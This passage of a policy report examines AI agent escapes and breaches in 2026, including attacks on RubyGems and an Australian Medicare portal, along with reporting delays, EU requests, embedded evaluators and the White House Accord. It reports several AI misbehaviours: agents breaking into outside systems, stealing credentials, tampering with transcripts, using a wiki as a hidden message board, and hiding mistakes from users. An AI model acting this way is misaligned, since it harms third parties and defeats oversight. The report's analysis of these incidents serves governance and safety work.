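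Some judgement would remain. Arnold and Llerena suggest basing reporting on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That is a good principle for drafting a list, but a developer could argue about it almost as easily as about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give an agency limited power to refine the categories, adding new kinds of event and dropping those that had become familiar.

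### Volume and false alarms

A wider duty would produce more reports, many of them about events that turned out not to matter. Arnold and Llerena do not estimate how many. In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and at least 20% of those in METR's sample showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. If every attempt were reportable, one test could generate hundreds of reports.

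False alarms arise because real escapes are rare compared with ordinary runs. Küsters calls this the base-rate problem. Suppose that a company runs a million agents and 100 of them escape. A monitor that catches 95% of escapes and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other runs would produce 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The share of alerts that were correct would be

$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

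The company would have to investigate more than ten alerts for each real escape. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but it does not show how many harmless runs the system would also have flagged. Küsters similarly distinguishes finding evidence in a known case from picking it out of millions of runs as they happen.

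A reporting law can keep most of this burden off the authority by covering only events that the company has confirmed. The company would still have to check its alerts, but it needs to do that anyway to keep control of its models. The law would also have to stop companies from postponing the check to delay a report, and New York's test of reasonable belief is one way to do so.

Broader duties could also make companies less open. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a warning that rules that unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting could leave government and industry less informed. METR's concern about deterring companies from inviting investigators suggests this risk is real.

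The warning is a good reason to keep near-miss reports short and confidential, but it does little to justify leaving them voluntary. OpenAI's disclosure was unusually detailed, but it came after the victim had made the attack public. OpenAI had the same opportunity to warn others after the earlier escapes, but the public learned of those only after the attack.

Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to limit the burden of reporting. Light reporting requirements could apply to many kinds of event and detailed ones to fewer. Companies could send a simple notice first and a fuller account after they had resolved the problem. They could also report less urgent events periodically, in anonymised and combined form. Minimum standards for risk assessment would keep companies from testing less to avoid having to report.

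Counting related events as one incident would also help. A developer could send a notice within days of confirming that agents had left their test environment or taken control of a protected system. It could report blocked attempts in a quarterly summary. Under this rule, OpenAI might have sent four notices between May and July, instead of one for each of the 700 agents that joined the attack.

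## Incidents that authorities learned of late, and the Commission's first formal requests

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach within about a day of linking the breach to its own agents. In other cases in 2026, authorities learned of incidents weeks or months after they happened, sometimes from a source other than the developer. OpenAI's agents attacked the software registry RubyGems in May and an Australian government health portal in June. Models from Anthropic and Google broke into outside organisations during tests that began in the spring.

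Authorities can learn of an incident late because the developer was slow to notice what its agents had done, or slow to tell anyone after noticing. Most reporting deadlines run from discovery, so they shorten only the second delay.

### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share Ruby code. On 11 May, unknown accounts began flooding it with malicious packages. New accounts appeared every two to three minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, and RubyGems closed registration for four days. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described the attack while it was still going on, but nobody named a culprit.

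On 11 September, researchers from the non-profit Nightingale Collective attributed the attack to OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* summarises their evidence. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the attacking agents had opened 49 of the same files as the OpenAI agents that used a German wiki as a message board. The attacking agents also ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation site, to fetch public information from British local government websites. The researchers say the agents also tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw.

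OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but described their tasks as "benign". It said it could not confirm the claims about exploiting flaws.

It is not known when OpenAI first learned of the attack. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) describes two possibilities, both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face breach, or it had found it and decided not to tell RubyGems. The wiki case makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* (The Business Times) reports that Reuters found OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI explained that it had not considered the wiki activity a security incident.

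A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Of the harms that the AI Act lists, serious harm to property comes closest, but "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could argue that agents fetching public web pages do not amount to a serious breach, but that argument is rather weak if the Commission's reading is correct, because these agents ran code on somebody else's servers and forced a widely used service to turn away new users for four days. OpenAI might still argue that the Act did not cover the models it was testing.

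### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal.

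Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. The breach occurred between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented it during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

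OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September to say that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or deleted data.

The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The breach was public by 24 September, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

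The government caused some of this delay. A reporting law could have prevented part of it by naming an office to receive urgent notices at any hour. The documents also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach to the AI Office.

### Anthropic, Google and a shared contractor

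On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. The next day, Commission officials said the company had told them before it told the public. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported that agents escaped their test environments because of a mistake by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for them. Google had the same problem in May, when Irregular was testing the Gemini model's hacking skills. Irregular told Gemini to obtain information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one, and it had accidentally left the test connected to the internet.

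Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real company's network. In two other runs, it found login details in public online repositories and used them to get into two more companies' systems. Google says Gemini stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, after the news about Hugging Face. Google informed the three companies and US federal authorities, but made no public statement until The Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents. Google confirmed them on 18 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few leading developers with no disclosed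 security lapse.

Google thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Many reporting laws also use harm as the criterion. But if a model enters three companies' systems, its testing environment has failed, whether or not the model causes harm.

The case also shows a weakness in deadlines that start when the developer discovers an incident. If a contractor notices an escape and says nothing for a month, the developer's deadline will not have started. Legislators could treat what a contractor knows as known to the developer, which would give developers a reason to require prompt notice in their contracts.

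### The delays compared

The table counts days from the event. Where only the month of the event is known, it gives a range.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Authority told | Public learned of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | From 11 May | Unknown | No formal report to the Commission by 18 September (130 days) | 11 September (123 days) |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | By 24 September (97 days) |
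| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July (91–120 days); exact date unknown | By 30 July; exact date unknown | 30 July (91–120 days) |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July (7–13 weeks) | By 18 September; exact date unknown | 18 September (110–140 days) |

Only the Medicare case has enough dates to separate the two delays. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A five-day deadline from discovery, like the one the EU's Code sets for serious cybersecurity breaches, would have required notice by 17 August and cut the total delay from 83 days to 59. Even an immediate report on 12 August would have come almost eight weeks after the breach.

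Google may have told federal authorities on the day it heard from Irregular or up to eight weeks later. In the RubyGems case, a reporting deadline would have made no difference if OpenAI had not found the attack before the researchers did.

To shorten the first delay, a law would have to make developers look for past incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old runs after the Hugging Face attack. A law could require every developer to do such a search once it confirms an escape, and to report the results by a fixed date. Searching billions of runs is expensive and would produce many false alarms, so the law might limit the search to runs that used similar tools or the same test environment.

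Reports from victims could also help authorities learn of incidents. RubyGems knew within a day that it was under attack, while OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done. An authority that heard from RubyGems in May could have asked each developer to check its logs for traffic to the registry.

### OpenAI at the Australian inquiry

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before an Australian parliamentary committee on AI. Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon began by apologising and admitted that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

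Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates. He said the company was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025 and would monitor the training of new models more closely. He called the Australian breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere.

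These promises address both delays. The review might uncover older incidents, and immediate notice would have reached Services Australia at least four weeks earlier. But Kwon's promises do not bind the company the way a law with penalties would.

The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released the emails and text messages on 23 November at a senator's request. By the start of December, the government had set up a taskforce and its agencies had carried out a rapid review, but Australia had not yet introduced a reporting duty in response. Information Age reports that the breach strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

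### OpenAI's own timetable

OpenAI had already published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. The company uses "misalignment" to mean behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It released six reports with the framework, including one on models that hid mistakes from users.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case for investigation. The company then assigns it to one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those that may require it to notify someone outside the company.

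A breach like the one in Australia would probably have gone into this last track, so the framework's targets would not have led to earlier notice. The framework is more useful for behaviour that no reporting law covers. The Code's deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

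### The Commission's requests of 29 August

The AI Office used its enforcement powers for the first time on 29 August, less than four weeks after it gained them. Mondaq describes two sets of formal requests for information.

The first set of requests covered safety and security, including how providers protect their models, use independent evaluators, and monitor models already on the market. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked them for those summaries and for details of how they comply with EU copyright law.

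Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety requests in two speeches. On 9 October, she told the AI Act's scientific panel that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the Commission asked, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen again listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, but did not name any company.

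All the companies had replied by 9 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, and the AI Office was analysing their answers. The Office has not published them.

### The questions of 6 November

On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists the following Monday that it wanted to know:

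- how many incidents had happened;
- what kinds of incident had happened in Europe;
- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

A working reporting system would already have supplied much of this information. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still had incomplete information. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

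Her remark that the companies had reported incidents is consistent with the Commission's statement about RubyGems, because OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but had filed nothing on RubyGems by 18 September. According to Euractiv, it had not reported the German wiki case by then either.

### Which companies received which requests

Press accounts from October make it harder to tell how many rounds of requests there were. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported similar news three days later. Euronews also reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

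These reports probably describe the August requests. The first report appeared on the day of Virkkunen's speech to the scientific panel, and journalists may have added the names she left out. This reading also fits the Commission's position on 31 July, when officials expected more information from both companies and were considering a more formal approach.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, is harder to reconcile with Virkkunen's account of requests in August and November. Its unnamed sources said that the Commission approached the two companies about the breaches in October and asked whether any organisation in the EU had been affected, which closely resembles the questions of 6 November. The sources may have given the wrong month, or the Commission may have made an earlier approach that Virkkunen did not mention. Her account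 is the better guide to the dates because she spoke on the record three days after the second round of requests.

### The cost of a wrong answer

OpenAI and Anthropic each risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if they intentionally or negligently ignore a request or give an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

This could make the November questions more useful than they appear. A company cannot say how many incidents it has had without searching its records, so the request puts some legal pressure on it to find incidents it has missed. Suppose a company reports four incidents in November and discovers a fifth in January. The Commission would struggle to show negligence if the company had searched carefully and explained which runs it had checked, but would have a much stronger case if the company had counted only the incidents already reported in newspapers.

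The Commission would still need a way to tell if an answer was wrong. Testing a model under Article 92 could show whether it tends to break out of its environment, but not how often it did so last May. To count those incidents, officials would need the developer's logs, or evidence from victims and outside researchers like those who investigated RubyGems.

### Towards formal proceedings

By 4 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings or begun a model evaluation. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, but might wait until January.

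Although the AI Act exempts research, the sources also suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This would avoid the dispute over what counts as a serious incident, since a company can assess risks badly even if no reportable harm follows. The dispute over unreleased models would remain, because the research exemption could also cover the duty to assess their risks.

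Proceedings could also increase tension with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

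## Voluntary access: government institutes, embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

For now, outsiders who want to examine an unreleased model usually need its developer's permission. By early December 2026, the European Commission had not used its power to test a model, and Illinois's compulsory audits will not begin until 2028. The British and American governments have obtained access for their testing institutes through agreements with the companies. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let independent evaluators work inside their offices.

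### What outsiders can learn at each depth

| Depth of access | Question it can answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help from the model? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A model before release | Does it have faults that the developer should fix first? | Whether the released version will behave in the same way |
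| A model with its safeguards off | What could it do if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights? | How often this would happen in normal use |
| Internal documents and logs | Does the evidence support the developer's claims, and what have its models done inside the company? | Anything the developer didn't record or hand over |
| Staff and systems | Why did the company make its decisions, and which records are missing? | Anything staff are afraid to mention |

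When a public model refuses to help a tester with a cyberattack, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not how good the attack would have been. Governments want to know that too, because a thief with the weights could run the model without the developer's filters.

When a model is tested before release, the developer can still act on the results. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cyber ability. But if a developer continues to train a model after the tests, the results describe an earlier version than the one released.

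Internal documents let an outsider check the company's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In an updated review, METR also noted that one respondent had never directly put the model's chance of doing such a job within three months below 50%, which testing the model could not have revealed.

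Anthropic's August risk report is a second example. The public version stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was consistent with that figure but gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold.

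An outsider can have one kind of deep access without another. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators from METR and Redwood could read OpenAI's transcripts and question its staff, but could not run the main model involved.

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Neither has statutory power to demand a model from a developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

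The American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute early access to significant new models (Digital Watch, *OpenAI and Anthropic sign AI safety deals with US government*). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes these agreements as memoranda of understanding. They stayed in place after the institute's reorganisation in 2025, and by May 2026 the government had extended them to Microsoft, Google and xAI.

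Developers sometimes give evaluators more than the model. From May 2025, AISI tried every week to get around the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools for this, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Repeated testing lets a company fix a weakness and have the same experts try to defeat the fix.

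No law requires either institute to publish its findings. Some results appear in the institutes' reports and some in the developers' system cards. There is good reason to withhold others, because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help people misuse the model.

One evaluation that AISI published in 2026 depended on OpenAI giving it GPT-6 Astra before release and switching off the classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. AISI ran the model in a full simulation, so no real organisation was at risk, and recorded whether it attacked targets outside its assigned task. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, tampering with software that others relied on. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The Next Web reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government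 tests* (2026).

Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. A test of the public product might have missed this, because the classifiers could have stopped the attack and hidden the model's tendency to attempt it. For the same reason, the 29.2% figure does not predict how often customers will see such behaviour. It is more relevant to OpenAI's own tests, in which agents sometimes run without the usual safeguards. AISI published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

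### Federal cybersecurity evaluations

Under Executive Order 14409, the government can also ask to examine frontier models 30 days before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) suggests that President Trump issued the order in response to the models' cybersecurity risks. The lawyer Tam describes the resulting framework for government cybersecurity evaluations as one of the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

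Perez points out that the order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. A company that refused to take part, or released a model despite a worrying result, would not break the order.

The framework also leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know. A test of hacking ability would not reveal whether a model had deceived its developer about something else. A company may also use a model internally for months before its planned release, and the 30-day period would cover only the last of those months.

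However, developers may follow a government request even when it is not legally binding. In June, OpenAI protested but delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Perez traces the government's leverage to the voluntary agreements. Two weeks before the press reported that delay, the Commerce Department had used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, so OpenAI had reason to think refusing could have consequences.

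### The September pledges

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host such evaluators. He also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate on it. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies.

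The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The details were harder to agree on. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR responded on 14 October by proposing private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

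### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced the next day that six METR employees had begun receiving this access. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

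Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. That is a stronger right than an Illinois auditor has under SB 315.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the deepest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

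Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their reasoning. It adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was more controversial. In September, it named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies had formed a joint business group in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The criticism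 is reasonable, because Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation contract if it offended Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It offered them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each has a separate task:

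| Organisation | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on using what staff tell them |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers one run, and the scope of a second assessment is not agreed |
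| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misalignment | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly. This is useful because a good score means little if the tests are poor.

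But the access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, whose group Nightingale traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

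OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would need to find evidence of it in the logs. Otherwise, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

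Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. The right is valuable because readers can otherwise mistake a narrow investigation for a finding that nothing is wrong, but they still do not learn what the employee said.

OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers may also make other staff reluctant to talk to assessors, whether or not it was justified. According to thezvi, the stated grounds involved inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. After their dismissal, the three researchers criticised the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

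None of the four tasks involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower. The pilot is a good start on several technical problems, but it does not yet fulfil Altman's September promise.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The text fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

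- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
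- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

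The third layer most resembles a statutory audit, but each company chooses its own auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, and left standards to later meetings. The auditor checks whether controls work "as intended", so a company with modest controls could get a good result. The auditor's report goes to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires it to be published or sent to the government.

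If an agent escaped from a test under these terms, the internal team would have to fix the problem and the board committee would hear about it. The developer would not have to tell any authority, and the terms set no deadline or penalty.

### Putting the accord into practice

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. According to Crowell & Moring, the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027.

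Members of the force met the signatories on 3 December and set the accord's first dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the timetable:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim for the board committee to meet and review compliance |

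The dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but they leave little time for a real audit. An auditor hired on December 31 would have a month before the board committee's meeting, and the minimum standards might not be ready until that day. The first review may therefore focus on whether the teams and policies exist.

Anthropic and OpenAI both connect their embedded evaluators with the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its assessments support its commitments to the White House. This is plausible because the accord calls only for an independent assessment of the company's controls, which is less than the employee-like access Altman pledged. Emphasising the accord lets OpenAI present the pilot as fulfilling a promise.

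### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary access can begin much sooner than a statutory duty. METR's team began receiving access at Anthropic about a month after Amodei's essay, while Illinois's audit duty will start almost 18 months after the governor signed the bill. The parties can also change a voluntary agreement as soon as they find that an evaluator needs more logs, but a legislature might take a year to amend a law.

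Developers may also share more with people they trust. A company that expects a fine is likely to send its lawyers to every meeting and answer only what the authority asks. An engineer working beside a trusted evaluator may explain why a test was badly designed before the evaluator knows to ask. Such openness matters most for the deepest access, because outsiders need help to understand a company's systems.

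The most common objection is that evaluators will become too friendly with their hosts. METR's record at Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. METR published a critical review in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. But METR is an established non-profit with a reputation to protect, and Anthropic had publicly committed to outside scrutiny. A new evaluator that depended on one developer for its income might be less willing to publish a critical review.

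### Who sets the terms

The developer's control over the terms is a more serious weakness. OpenAI decided whom to invite, what they could study and for how long, and it can decline to renew the arrangement when the pilot ends. An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but it then gets no access, and the company may find another evaluator that accepts them.

A court can order a company to hand over records that a voluntary agreement leaves out. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but the state can ask the court to order it to produce relevant records, and OpenAI cannot limit that request to a single training run.

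Companies can also abandon their commitments. In 2023, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

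Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe if others continued with weaker protections. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also thought that some of the strictest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone.

These are serious reasons, and the revision also introduced the regular risk reports that METR later reviewed, so outsiders gained information even though they lost the promise to pause. But the original pledge was meant for situations in which pausing would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew it because of that disadvantage. The same reasoning could apply to embedded evaluators. If a rival released models faster because it had no evaluators to satisfy, Anthropic or OpenAI could conclude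 that it could not keep accepting close scrutiny unless its rivals did too.

A company can remove outside evaluators by rewriting its own policy unless the law requires a minimum level of access for them. California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but it sets no such minimum and allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it discloses the change.

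## Safety cases: arguing that a model or a training run is safe

In a safety case, a developer explains in writing why it thinks its model is safe, and the developer bears the burden of proof. An outside evaluator might not learn that exact reasoning from the developer's logs alone.

A lack of evidence is a reason to wait if the developer has to show that a model is safe, but it works in the developer's favour if officials can stop the model only by showing that it is dangerous.

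### The parts of a safety case

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A full case has five parts:

- The claim names the system, the harm in question, the setting and the level of risk that counts as acceptable.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking it into narrower claims.
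- The evidence includes test results, design records and published research.
- The assumptions are conditions that must hold for the argument to work, such as that only the company's staff can use the model.
- Defeaters are objections that would overturn the argument if they were true. The developer has to answer them or admit that they remain open.

Safety cases can easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a template from the UK AI Security Institute in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A low score on a hacking test supports that claim only if the test covers the relevant attacks and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Reviewers can challenge those two assumptions only if the safety case includes them.

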